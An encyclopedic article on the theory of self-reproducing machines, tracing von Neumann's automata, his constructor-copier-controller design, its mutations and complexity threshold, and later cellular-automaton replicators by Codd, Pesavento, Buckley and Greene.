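# Self-reproducing and self-modifying machines: the theory from von Neumann's automata to language-model agents

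## Machines, descriptions and cellular automata

A self-reproducing machine builds another working machine of its own kind, which can then do the same. A self-modifying machine changes its own program, parameters or goals. The theory of such machines began with John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician who set out in the late 1940s to build a general theory of automata, abstract machines whose present state and input determine their next state. He lectured on it in 1948 and 1949 and died in 1957 with the main manuscript unfinished. Taylor and Dorin's history *From Idea to Reality* stresses his hope that reproduction and evolution would yield automata complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. Logicians and artificial life researchers have since extended the theory, and experimenters now test whether AI systems can copy themselves or rewrite their own code.

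The theory starts from a puzzle about machine tools. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it makes for other machines. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966) gives a general reason for this. An automaton A that can make an automaton B must contain a complete description of B, as well as rules for what to do during the building, so B should be simpler than A. If that is right, no machine can build another as complicated as itself, and a series of machines in which each builds the next must get simpler until it reaches one that can build nothing.

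Organisms do not behave like this. Their offspring are as complicated as they are, and over long periods of evolution their descendants have become more complicated. Von Neumann accepted that in heredity a gene needs no complete description of the animal, because it acts inside another animal of the same kind, where a few cues may be enough. But he denied that this helps explain evolution, which began with simple entities in lifeless surroundings that could not have supplied the missing information.

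None of this is a proof, and von Neumann did not claim that it was. He had not defined "complication", by which he meant roughly the capacity to do difficult and involved things, and he was willing to count elementary parts because he had no better measure. In his 1948 lecture *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he called the situation "an apparent conflict of plausibility and evidence". To address it, he set aside organisms, which nobody understood well enough, and studied machines that a finite set of axioms specifies completely. For that he needed exact notions of a machine, of a description, and of the space in which a machine builds.

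### Automata and their encodings

A finite automaton has a finite set of states *Q*, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a rule that assigns a next state to every pair of state and input:

δ : *Q* × Σ → *Q*

A finite automaton needs only two states to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the state "even", switches state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0. Because its states are its only memory, a finite automaton cannot count without limit, so it cannot check whether a string of any length has as many 0s as 1s.

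A Turing machine escapes this limit because it has a tape to write on. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, introduced it as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. The tape is a row of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and the machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine what it writes there, which way it moves, and what state it enters next. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the rule is now

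δ : *Q* × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × *Q*

Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each digit. It needs four states:

| State | Scanned symbol | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | blank | 0 | right | q₂ |
| q₂ | blank | blank | right | q₃ |
| q₃ | blank | 1 | right | q₄ |
| q₄ | blank | blank | right | q₁ |

The table is the whole machine, and a table is text. Turing turned it into a single string as follows. He wrote the state qᵢ as D followed by *i* copies of A. He numbered the symbols (blank is 0, the digit 0 is 1, the digit 1 is 2) and wrote symbol number *j* as D followed by *j* copies of C. The top row of the table then reads DADDCRDAA. Replacing A, C, D and R by 1, 2, 3 and 5 gives 313325311. If each row ends with a 7 as a separator, the complete machine becomes the integer

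31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317

and anyone who knows the scheme can recover the table from it. A number that picks out a program in this way is a program index, and logicians write φₑ for the function that program number *e* computes. Each index belongs to one program, but one behaviour has many indices. Turing added a row for a situation that never arises and got a second, longer number for a machine that prints exactly the same digits.

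The encoding matters here because it makes a machine into something that another machine can take as input.

### From universal machine to universal constructor

Turing used this to design a universal machine, U. When the tape of U begins with the encoded table of some machine M, U prints the same sequence that M would print. Its tape holds M's program and a running record of M's successive situations, each consisting of M's tape, scanned square and state. In each cycle, U reads the state and scanned symbol from the latest entry in the record, finds the row of the program that begins with that pair, and writes a new entry as the row directs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that U treats both the program and the record as strings of letters to compare, mark and copy. U's own table stays the same whichever M it imitates.

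U's ability to imitate any machine M should seem impossible for much the same reason that self-reproduction does. Von Neumann asked how one automaton can be at least as effective as every other, including one twice its size. It can because the extra size goes onto the tape, in a description that contains everything specific to M. U only supplies the general ability to follow descriptions.

Von Neumann found Turing's procedure "too narrow in one respect only", because its output is a marked tape and he needed a machine whose output is other machines. The corresponding device is a universal constructor, a fixed machine that can build any machine in a stated class when given that machine's description. This resolves part of the puzzle, since a constructor of modest size can build things much larger than itself if someone supplies a long enough description. But the description should count as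 part of the builder, and then the puzzle remains. He conceded that, on any reasonable view of complexity, a complete description of a machine is as complex as the machine, so the constructor and description together are still more complex than the product.

A Turing machine also differs from a constructor in that it writes on a tape, which is a different kind of thing from the machine itself. However much it writes, it never produces a second working Turing machine. A constructor has to work on the same kind of material it is made of. Von Neumann first imagined a machine in a container of floating parts, catching them and joining them together. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam then suggested a grid of cells, a medium easier to treat mathematically.

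### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a grid of identical finite automata that all follow one local rule. Its definition has four ingredients:

- a grid, usually the points with whole-number coordinates in one, two or more dimensions;
- a finite set *S* of states that each cell can take;
- a neighbourhood, which is a finite list of offsets n₁, …, nₘ telling each cell where to look;
- a local rule *f* that takes the *m* states found there and returns one state.

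A configuration assigns a state to every cell of the grid. If *c*ₜ is the configuration at time *t*, then the state of cell *x* one step later is

*c*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *f*( *c*ₜ(*x* + n₁), …, *c*ₜ(*x* + nₘ) )

In the standard case, all cells change at the same moment and by the same rule. The course text *Cellular Automata* (2026) describes this case as synchronous and uniform.

Most work on reproduction also requires a quiescent state, a state *q* with *f*(*q*, …, *q*) = *q*. An area filled with it stays unchanged until activity arrives from outside. LifeWiki's *Cellular automaton* gives the example of the Game of Life, John Conway's two-state automaton, where "off" is quiescent and "on" is not. If every cell in the grid is on, each has eight live neighbours, which is too many for it to survive, so every cell turns off at the next step. With a quiescent state, a machine in empty space can be defined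 as a finite pattern of non-quiescent cells surrounded by quiescent ones. Since influence travels only from neighbour to neighbour, the pattern is still finite after any number of steps. Building something means putting a distant group of quiescent cells into the right states.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* has an example small enough to work by hand. Students sit in a row, and each wears a hat to the next class if exactly one of the two classmates beside her wears one now. The grid is a line, the states are 1 (hat) and 0 (no hat), the neighbourhood is the pair of offsets −1 and +1, and the rule is *f*(*a*, *b*) = 1 if *a* and *b* differ and 0 if they agree. Since *f*(0, 0) = 0, the state 0 is quiescent. Starting from a single hat in the middle:

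| Cell | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *t* = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *t* = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *t* = 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the first step, cells −1 and 1 each have exactly one neighbour that is on, so they switch on. Cell 0 has none, so it switches off. At the second step, both of cell 0's neighbours are on, which the rule treats the same as none, so cell 0 stays off. Cells −2 and 2 switch on, and cells −1 and 1 switch off. The third step follows the same rule.

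By *t* = 2 the row contains two copies of the pattern it started with. The same happens with wider patterns, so a pair of adjacent 1s becomes two such pairs after two steps. Yet the pattern contains no description of itself and no part that builds anything. The rule alone produces the copies, and it would copy any other pattern too. Whether this counts as self-reproduction depends on how one defines the term, and several other terms in this subject also need careful definition.

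### Copying, reproduction, modification and improvement

Copying means duplicating a description without interpreting it. Von Neumann's example was the office machine that reads a punched tape and punches an identical one. Such a machine can produce a tape describing something far more complicated than itself, but only because it received an identical tape as input. Von Neumann remarked that two copies of a description are "in no sense of higher order than the thing itself".

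Self-reproduction requires a system to produce a second working system that can reproduce in turn. A growing crystal seems to meet this requirement, but few people want to count it as self-reproducing. Von Neumann proposed to exclude crystals by also requiring that the system can undergo changes that its offspring inherit.

Reproduction with inherited changes may not lead to greater complexity. Nils Aall Barricelli, a pioneer of evolution experiments on computers, began with simulations on graph paper in which each non-zero integer *n* placed a copy of itself *n* squares away, to the right or left according to its sign. When two integers would have been copied to the same square, a different integer appeared there, which gave the system mutation. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the population adapted to its conditions and stabilized, and Barricelli was dissatisfied because his numbers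 would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". His elementary parts could already reproduce, so he had also assumed the ability that von Neumann wanted to explain.

A system modifies itself when it changes its own program, parameters or goals, and the change may well be for the worse. Suppose a computer runs Turing's alternating program from memory that the program can overwrite. The row for q₃ is encoded as 31113322531111. If an extra instruction in the program deletes one of the 2s in that row, "write 1" becomes "write 0", and from then on the machine prints only 0s instead of alternating between 0 and 1.

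A system improves itself when it produces a better version of itself, and whether a version is better depends on the measure. Barricelli's population became better fitted to its surroundings but not more complex. Von Neumann listed self-reproduction and improvement as separate research questions. He asked whether an automaton can construct others exactly like it, and promised a positive answer. He also asked whether construction can progress from simpler automata to more complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient ones. He did not promise an answer to that question, saying that nobody had yet defined "efficiency" precisely enough.

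### The regress

Even self-reproduction without improvement seems to face a logical obstacle. If a machine reproduces by following a plan that it carries, its offspring must also carry a plan, or it could not reproduce in turn. The plan must therefore describe a machine with a plan inside it, so it must contain a plan of the plan, which must contain another, and so on without end.

Von Neumann put the difficulty as a count of cells. Let a machine in a two-dimensional cellular automaton fit inside a rectangle of α by β cells, so that it has at most αβ of them. A direct description lists the state of every cell, which takes αβ numbers, and six more numbers give the size and position of the rectangle. With one punctuation mark after each number, the description occupies at least

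2(αβ + 6) = 2αβ + 12

cells. A machine in a 10-by-10 rectangle has at most 100 cells, and its plan needs 212 or more. If the designer enlarges the machine to 212 cells to make room, the new plan needs at least 436. The plan stays ahead at every size, because no positive number *n* satisfies *n* = 2*n* + 12.

The arithmetic assumes that the plan has a separate entry for each cell. A machine with a lot of repetition could have a shorter plan with, for example, a single instruction to fill a whole block with one state. Von Neumann acknowledged that many variants were possible but said that none he knew of removed the difficulty when used directly. Shorter notation reduces the size of the plan, but it doesn't settle what the plan should contain where it has to describe itself. Von Neumann's solution was to have the machine copy its description as well as follow it. Stephen Kleene's recursion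 theorem of 1938 had already supplied a counterpart for programs.

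## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, 1948–1949

In September 1948, in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, von Neumann first described a machine that both follows and copies its own description. He described it again in December 1949, in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois. The Illinois text comes from a poor typescript of a lost recording. After von Neumann's death, his editor Arthur Burks repaired the text with the help of listeners' notes.

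The letters below follow von Neumann's Illinois lectures, where D is an extra device that the machine builds and φ(X) is the description of a machine X. In his 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, D is the whole working machine and F is the extra device.

### The kinematic model

Both lectures use the container of floating parts, with an unlimited supply of each kind. The machine can both build assemblies and take them apart. Burks called this the kinematic model, because it deals with movement, contact and joining but ignores force and energy. Von Neumann planned to come back to energy later, perhaps by adding a battery to the list of parts.

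A lot depends on that list. If a single part could already do what an organism does, nothing would remain to explain. If the parts were atoms, the theory would get stuck in quantum chemistry before it reached any question about organization. Von Neumann aimed somewhere in between, at about a dozen kinds of part, and admitted that only common sense could justify the choice. Burks reconstructed a list of eight from the notes and memories of a few friends who had heard him speak in June 1948:

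- four parts that handle signals: one passes on a signal from either of two inputs, one requires both, one requires the first without the second, and one is a source of signals;
- a girder, which is rigid and carries no signals;
- a welding part and a cutting part;
- a muscle, which shrinks to zero length while it receives a signal.

Burks also worked out how the machine could use muscles to join two girders. One muscle runs from the end of the first girder to the end of the second, and another runs from the first girder to the tip of a welding part. A signal makes both muscles contract, which brings the two ends and the tip together. A signal to the welding part then joins the girders, and they stay joined when the muscles relax. To identify a part it has caught, the machine touches it with two protruding signal parts and runs tests. For example, a girder blocks a signal, while a muscle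 contracts when it receives one. Von Neumann seems not to have discussed how the machine attaches and releases muscles.

The tape that holds the description consists of the same parts as the machine, unlike Turing's tape. It is a chain of girders that stores one binary digit at each joint. A side girder at the joint means 1, and a bare joint means 0. The machine writes a 1 by attaching a side girder and erases it by cutting the girder off.

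### Why the machine carries a description

A self-reproducing machine does not obviously need a tape. Von Neumann considered a machine tool that scans any object, lists its parts and connections, and builds a copy from the list. If the tool could do this to itself, it would come close to reproducing itself.

In 1949 von Neumann preferred a ready-made description for practical reasons. The parts of a machine connect in all directions, so an inspector has trouble keeping track of which ones it has already checked, whereas a description in the form of a chain can be read from one end to the other.

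In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann gave a deeper reason for having the machine read a description from a tape instead of inspecting the original. To find out what state a part is in, the inspecting machine has to stimulate it and observe the reaction. If the original is running, the stimulus may set off other parts and change the machine during the inspection. A tape is passive enough to be read without changing. He also thought it very likely that a machine that got its description by inspecting a working original would run into the logical paradoxes of self-reference, but he did not prove this.

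### The design, step by step

The machine has three parts, and each is simple to state.

**A** is the constructor. Given the chain φ(X), it builds X from the floating parts, using up the chain as it goes. Von Neumann suggested that φ(X) should list the steps for building X in order, which is easier to follow than a plan of the finished object.

**B** is the copier. It takes any description, uses it up, and produces two copies. It does no interpreting.

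**C**, the controller, switches on B and then A. It then attaches the new machine to the remaining copy of the description and separates both from the original machine.

For any machine X, then, A + B + C with the tape φ(X) produces X with the tape φ(X). The last move is to let X be A + B + C itself:

| Stage | Machines | Tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | the parent, A + B + C | one φ(A + B + C), on the parent |
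| B has copied | the parent | two |
| A has built | the parent and its offspring | one, since A used up the other |
| C has tied and cut | the parent and its offspring | one, on the offspring |

The offspring is now exactly what the parent was at the start and can repeat the process, but the parent can't because it has no tape left. The number of complete systems therefore stays at one, and each generation leaves behind a constructor without a tape. Burks pointed out the easy remedy of having B make three copies. A uses up one, and the parent and the offspring get one each. In the 1948 version, A instead builds first, and B then copies the instruction for the offspring.

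The regress of plans within plans stops because φ(A + B + C) describes only the three parts. The 1948 lecture adds that each machine's description includes an empty place for a tape, but not the tape itself. B makes the offspring's tape by copying the parent's, so it needs no plan of the tape. The machine interprets its description once to build the offspring's body and copies it once to make the offspring's tape.

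In the earlier count of cells, the plan was too long at every size because it had to fit inside the machine it described. With a copier, the plan covers only the machine's cells and lies outside them, and B duplicates it for the next generation. B has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann identified copying the plan as the step that gets around the rule that a builder must exceed what it builds.

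Von Neumann argued that the design is not circular, even though C helps build a machine that contains C. He specified A, B and C to work for every X, without mentioning any particular one. φ(A + B + C) can be written only after their design is complete, and writing it does not change the design. He also stressed that none of the three can reproduce itself alone. A turns descriptions into machines, B turns one description into two, and C only starts them and does some tying and cutting.

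All of this assumes that someone can design A. Von Neumann said that the work would be laborious but not difficult in principle, since it resembled what Turing had already done for computation. *Towards a Self-Replicating Turing Machine* (Lano, 2023) illustrates some of the work involved. Lano simulated simple machines made from plain cubes, cubes that expand to push others, and cubes that glue. His first builder could turn a coded strip into any flat shape two cubes wide, but it could not build itself, so he divided the constructor into a part that builds components and a part that assembles them. He left open how a machine would tell the kinds of cube apart if they looked alike, a problem he called important and non-trivial. Von Neumann had touched on the same problem with his two protruding signal parts.

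### A passenger

A machine that only reproduces is of little use. Let D be any other automaton, say one that adds two numbers, and give the original machine a longer tape, φ(A + B + C + D). The same three steps now produce

A + B + C + D, carrying φ(A + B + C + D)

The offspring has an adder that its parent lacked, and every later generation has one too, because the tape now describes the whole body of the machine that carries it. D takes no part in reproduction, so it can be almost anything that doesn't interfere with the rest. Von Neumann compared this to a gene that reproduces and also causes an enzyme to be produced.

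### Three mutations

Von Neumann used "mutation" to mean a random change to one element anywhere in the system. Its effect depends on where it happens, as in the machine that has the adder in its body and a description of the adder on its tape.

Suppose the tape's description of D, which adds, is changed to describe D′, which subtracts. The parent still adds because its own body has not changed. A builds a machine with a subtractor, and B copies the altered tape for it. The offspring and all its descendants subtract, so the mutation is inherited and is not lethal.

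If a mutation changes the description of the constructor A, the parent's own constructor still works, so it builds an offspring from the altered tape. That offspring inherits the mutation as a defective constructor, A′, which cannot build anything, so the offspring is sterile. If the parent has kept a copy of the altered tape, all its later offspring will be sterile too.

A change to the parent's body that leaves its tape intact is not passed on to its offspring. If the parent's adder turns into a subtractor, for example, the parent subtracts but its offspring add. Damage to the body of A, B or C will usually keep the parent from completing its reproduction, which ends the line. For instance, C might switch on A at the wrong moment.

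| Changed element | Parent | Offspring | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D on the tape | adds | subtracts | subtract |
| A on the tape | adds | sterile | none |
| D in the body | subtracts | adds | add |
| A, B or C in the body | usually cannot reproduce | none | none |

A change to the description of A, B or C would be passed on if it left A working, although von Neumann wrote as though every such change sterilized the next generation. There is still good reason to expect A to change very little. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, notes that A embodies a code, which assigns a building operation to each symbol. Changing one assignment changes the meaning of every instruction that uses that symbol. He argues that machines that evolved under this scheme would keep their code almost fixed, as organisms on Earth have done.

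The design thus meets von Neumann's own condition for excluding crystals, that offspring can inherit changes. In the later manuscript, he also saw no difficulty in adding devices that alter parts of the machine's own tape in response to stimuli it has received. Its offspring would then inherit some results of its experience. He thought this was clearly a step in the right direction for a theory of evolution, but that it needed a great deal more analysis, which he did not carry out.

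### The parallel with cells

When von Neumann gave these lectures, nobody knew the structure of DNA, which Watson and Crick published in 1953. Cells turned out to use DNA in the same two ways his machine uses its tape. Enzymes called polymerases copy it, including the stretches that code for nothing, and ribosomes build proteins by following transcripts of it. In 1948 von Neumann compared the instruction to a gene, and B's copying to the duplication of genetic material.

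In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had written that chromosomes were both the architect's plan and the builder's craft. Rocha quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who considered this a mistake that von Neumann's separation of description and constructor corrects. In Brenner's view, the code contains a description of the builder but not the builder itself.

Cells do not divide neatly into A, B and C, though. Lano identifies the copier with the machinery that duplicates bacterial DNA, whereas Walker and Davies (2012), in *The Algorithmic Origins of Life*, treat the polymerases as the controller. More importantly, they point out that a ribosome can string together any sequence of the coded amino acids but does not directly build another ribosome, let alone a cell. DNA also does not describe a whole cell. Some components, such as lipids, assemble themselves without being encoded in the genome,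 and part of what a cell needs to reproduce lies in its current state, including which genes are active.

Von Neumann already supposed that genes give only cues, and he thought nobody would really understand natural reproduction without understanding such shortcuts. In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp call his designs strikingly prescient about DNA but consider it unsettled what specific benefits come from reproducing with a separate description.

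### The complexity threshold

Von Neumann intended the design to help with the puzzle about "complication", a word he used informally for what an object can do rather than how intricate the object is. By this measure, a heap of ten thousand parts is less complicated than a small calculator.

Von Neumann concluded that machines above a minimum level of complication can build others at least as complicated as themselves, while those below it can build only less complicated ones. Above that level, the process can become "explosive", with each generation more complicated than the one before.

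Self-reproduction marks the threshold because the offspring are no simpler than their parents, so an improvement can last long enough for another to be added to it. If every machine were a little simpler than its maker, any improvement would soon disappear. In this design, improvements don't require a new method of reproduction, since the same A, B and C work for every D. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom *From Idea to Reality* quotes, saw this as von Neumann's explanation of how evolution can go on indefinitely, because the basic machinery stays the same and only the instructions need to change and grow.

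Von Neumann said he had no good estimate of the threshold. Using the number of elementary parts as a crude measure, and assuming one or two dozen simple kinds of part, he guessed that the minimum was in the millions. A number that large makes it hard to see how the first such machine could arise by chance. He remarked that once one exists, there will be many, because later machines come from reproduction rather than chance, but how the first one arises was outside the problem he was studying.

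Von Neumann's argument for a complexity threshold is weaker than his argument for the machine. If the design works, it refutes by counterexample the general claim that a product must always be simpler than its maker. Showing that the claim holds below some level would require a proof that every machine under a certain size degenerates, which he did not offer. In 1948 he said only that the lower levels were "probably" degenerative, and in the later manuscript he said he could not show his constructions to be optimal or his assumptions minimal. A working design therefore sets only an upper limit on the threshold, since someone may find a smaller design that works. The threshold also depends on the parts used, as Barricelli's self-copying integers show.

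Von Neumann proved even less about growth. When A + B + C builds A + B + C + D, the new body is larger, but the parent's tape already described D, and he insisted on counting the tape as part of the machine. A real increase requires a change to the tape that gives the offspring a new ability, and he expected most random changes to be lethal.

McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, nevertheless argues that von Neumann's real problem was the growth of complexity, and that later readers, starting with Burks, mistook it for the problem of self-reproduction. On his reading, von Neumann's achievement was a family of machines, from simple to complicated, that share A, B and C but differ in D. All of them can reproduce, and mutations of the tape connect the simple ones to the complicated ones. McMullin adds that having machines which all reproduce is necessary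 for Darwinian selection but not sufficient. The Illinois lecture supports his account of von Neumann's aim, since it starts with the problem of complication and introduces the machine to address it. The existence of a path to greater complexity doesn't show that a population would take it, which experimenters later tested with evolving programs.

Nobody has turned von Neumann's notion into an agreed measure. A common substitute is the length of the shortest program that specifies an object. Walker and Davies use it to separate trivial replicators from non-trivial ones. A crystal repeats one unit, so a program much shorter than the crystal can specify it, whereas a non-trivial replicator needs instructions about as complex as itself. This length correctly classes crystals as trivial, but it measures how hard an object is to describe, and von Neumann was asking what the object can do. A random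 jumble of parts does nothing, yet it has no short description either. If D were such a jumble, it would lengthen the shortest description of the machine without adding to its abilities.

A machine with a fairly short description can also be as complicated as any computer in what it can do. Von Neumann believed that it is easier to say what simple objects do than to build them, and that the reverse is true of very complicated ones. Burks found the remark puzzling and wrote to the logician Kurt Gödel, who suggested the universal Turing machine as the limiting case. The machine's table is finite, but its behaviour has no complete finite description of the kind Gödel had in mind, because no procedure can predict it in every case and one could only go through the cases one by one.

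### The five questions

In his 1952 manuscript, von Neumann organized the subject under five questions, which make it easier to see how far his 1948–1949 design had progressed.

- **Logical universality.** When can a class of automata carry out every logical operation that finite means allow? Turing had answered this, and von Neumann took the answer over.
- **Constructibility.** Can one automaton build another out of raw materials, and which ones can it build? The kinematic model gives the question a definite meaning, and A is supposed to be such a builder.
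- **Construction universality.** Can a single automaton build every other, given a suitable description? This is what the design requires of A.
- **Self-reproduction.** Can an automaton build others exactly like itself, and perform further tasks as well? The design answers both parts, the second by means of D.
- **Evolution.** Can construction lead to more complicated and more efficient automata? The design contributes inheritable mutation. Von Neumann added that machines reproducing in a shared space would come into conflict, as natural selection requires, but he left the conditions for this unexplored.

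Von Neumann gave a complete argument that a universal constructor, if one exists, can reproduce when combined with a copier and a controller. For the constructor itself, however, he gave only a list of parts in his lectures and said he was confident that the design could be worked out. He set out to supply the missing details in a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell, where he could specify every part of the machine exactly and the machine no longer had to collect floating parts.

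## Self-reproduction in cellular automata, from 1952

To base a proof on the machine of floating parts, von Neumann would have had to state exactly how every kind of part moves and what happens when parts meet. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, thought that rules both complete and simple would be hard to find. He also doubted that they would be worth the effort, since the parts are too crude for anyone to learn chemistry from them and their motion has no bearing on logic. The grid that Ulam suggested needs no rules of motion, because its cells stay in place and only their states change. A machine on the grid "moves" an object by building a copy elsewhere and erasing the original.

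Von Neumann started his manuscript on the grid in late September 1952 and worked on it for about a year. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, he first presented it publicly in March 1953, in the last of four lectures at Princeton.

### The 29 states

Each cell is a square that reacts to its own state and to the states of the four cells with which it shares a side. Its 29 states fall into five groups:

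| Group | States | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | 1 | blank space, which changes only when a pulse arrives |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | a wire pointing in one of four directions, either resting or carrying a pulse |
| Special transmission | 8 | a second kind of wire, with the same directions and the same two conditions |
| Confluent | 4 | a junction that combines pulses and sends them on |
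| Sensitized | 8 | a cell under construction |

A transmission cell emits a pulse one step after any of its inputs delivers one, so it computes "or". A confluent cell emits a pulse only if every ordinary wire leading into it delivers one at the same time, so it computes "and". Two steps later, it sends the result into every neighbouring wire that does not point back at it. Simple circuits can use these delays to turn one pulse into a sequence. If a pulse splits into three that travel along paths of different lengths before rejoining, they can come out as 10101, where 1 is a pulse and 0 is a step without one.

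To build something, a machine sends such a sequence into a blank cell through a wire that points at it. The first pulse makes the cell sensitized. From then on, the cell changes at every step according to whether a pulse arrives, and its sensitized state records the signals so far. The sequence 1010, for example, makes an ordinary wire that points down:

| Signal | State of the cell afterwards |
|---|---|
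| – | blank |
| 1 | S |
| 0 | S₀ |
| 1 | S₀₁ |
| 0 | ordinary transmission, pointing down, resting |

The sequence 1111 makes a confluent cell, and 1101 makes a special wire that points left. Three signals after the first pulse can distinguish only eight results, but von Neumann needed nine: four ordinary wires, four special wires and the confluent cell. He therefore made 1000 lead to another sensitized state, which needs a fifth signal, so that 10000, for example, makes an ordinary wire that points right.

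Erasing a cell takes a single step. A pulse from a special wire blanks an ordinary or confluent cell, and a pulse from an ordinary wire blanks a special cell. Von Neumann needed two kinds of wire so that each could erase the other.

None of the 29 states computes "not". A "not" cell would emit pulses whenever nothing arrived, so a half-built machine that contained one could start running and disrupt its own construction. For the same reason, all nine kinds of cell that a machine can build start at rest. Von Neumann obtained "not" indirectly, through erasure. When the sequence 11111 reaches a confluent cell through a special wire, the first pulse erases the cell and the other four rebuild it. Until then, the cell blocks any signal that would have passed through it, so one signal stops another.

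### The arm, the tape and the order of operations

The constructing arm consists of an ordinary wire and a special wire that run side by side from the machine to the building site. To lengthen the arm, the machine uses each wire to rebuild the other. In Burks's example, pulses along the special wire first turn the blank cell ahead into a special cell that points down. More pulses pass through that cell to create a second special cell, which points back at the tip of the ordinary wire. One pulse along this path erases the tip, and the sequence 10000 rebuilds it so that it points forward. A few more sequences finish the advance. Other sequences make the arm retreat by one cell and leave the two cells it vacates in any chosen resting states.

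The tape is a row of cells in which a blank means 0 and an ordinary wire pointing down means 1. To read a cell, the machine sends 10101 along a loop that runs out above the tape, down through the cell and back underneath. If the cell holds a 1, it is already a wire, and all of 10101 comes back. If it holds a 0, the first four signals turn the blank into a wire and only the last pulse gets through, so the machine receives 00001. Either way the cell now holds a 1, so the machine has to restore the old value before it moves on.

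For a machine that fits in a rectangle, the tape lists the rectangle's position and size and then the state of each cell. Reproduction proceeds as follows:

1. The machine reads the position and size and extends its arm to the top of the empty site.
2. The arm advances across the site and then retreats, setting two cells at each step back as the tape directs. It moves down two rows and repeats this until it has filled the rectangle. Because it builds only while retreating, it never has to cross anything it has already built.
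3. The machine reads the description again, and this time the arm writes the same symbols onto a new tape attached to the offspring. A tape is only a very thin machine with two kinds of cell, so the same arm can build it.
4. The arm sends a starting pulse into the lowest cell on the left of the offspring and withdraws, leaving blank cells behind.

The constructor and copier of the 1948–1949 design share one arm and one tape reader, and differ only in what the control does with the symbols read from the tape.

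### From the proof to running machines

Von Neumann's manuscript stops before the tape unit is complete. In his preface to von Neumann's book, Burks described errors in the manuscript that ranged from slips to faults requiring considerable redesign. Many spread because later parts of the machine reuse earlier ones, but all were correctable. Burks finished the design in a closing chapter, with the constructing arm and the reading loop described above, and James Thatcher later simplified some of the components. Sipper's *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication* cites estimates of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the constructor. The estimates vary so much because the result was an existence proof, and nobody had laid out the whole machine cell by cell.

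E. F. Codd, who later invented the relational database, reduced the number of states to 8 in 1968. His machine was also only a design until Hutton (2010) found several errors in it, corrected them with minor changes, and built it. The body measures 22,254 by 55,601 cells, and the tape has 208 million. Hutton estimated in *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer* that a desktop computer running 50 million steps per second would need 1,000 years to produce one copy. In *brains versus the exponential*, Hutton (2011) calculated that if computers kept doubling in speed every 18 months, the run would finish earliest if it started in 2023.

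Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili implemented von Neumann's machine in 1994, with one change to the rule. Von Neumann's rule had no state in which two wires could cross, so he sent all signals through one shared wire, each with its own code, which took up a lot of space. Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, added three confluent states that let signals cross, and also used confluent cells as one-bit memories. His machine scans its tape several times and copies the tape before it builds the offspring's body. The design was compact, but in 1995 nobody had yet seen it complete a copy, because a simulator running 1,000 steps per second would have needed two years.

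In 2008 the free simulator Golly began to support these rules with hashlife, an algorithm that stores the futures it computes for blocks of cells and reuses them when the same blocks recur. Pesavento's machine now runs in minutes. That same year, William Buckley published a complete replicator that used von Neumann's original 29 states, 56 years after von Neumann began his manuscript.

| Machine | States | Cells in the body | Cells in the tape | Steps per copy |
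|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesavento, 1995 | 32 | 6,329 | 145,315 | 63 billion |
| Buckley, 2008 | 29 | 18,589 | 294,844 | 261 billion |
| Codd, corrected by Hutton, 2010 | 8 | over 45 million | 208 million | about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

Fewer states make a simpler rule, but the machine then needs many cells to do what one cell does under a richer rule. The machine's size also depends on its design. In the 1970s Devore simplified Codd's system to about 100,000 cells. Hightower built that version in 1992, according to *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), a post on the mathematician Adam Goucher's blog, cp4space.

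### Replicators in the Game of Life

In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Conway sketched a universal constructor for this rule, but nobody has built it. Later designers worked with gliders, five-cell patterns that travel diagonally and can produce other objects when they collide.

In November 2013 Dave Greene published the linear propagator, a pattern whose memory is a long loop of gliders. LifeWiki's *Linear propagator* lists 290,096 live cells spread over a square almost 15 million cells wide. The pattern builds a copy of itself 256 cells to the north in about 237 million steps. In the smallest of his three versions, the gliders pass through the machinery three times per cycle, twice to build the offspring's body and once to copy the memory.

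People dispute whether this is a replicator, because each parent can have only one offspring, which then blocks the parent. The number of patterns able to reproduce so never rises above one. Greene himself called the design unsatisfactory in his 2013 blog post *New Technology from the Replicator Project* and wanted one that would fill space.

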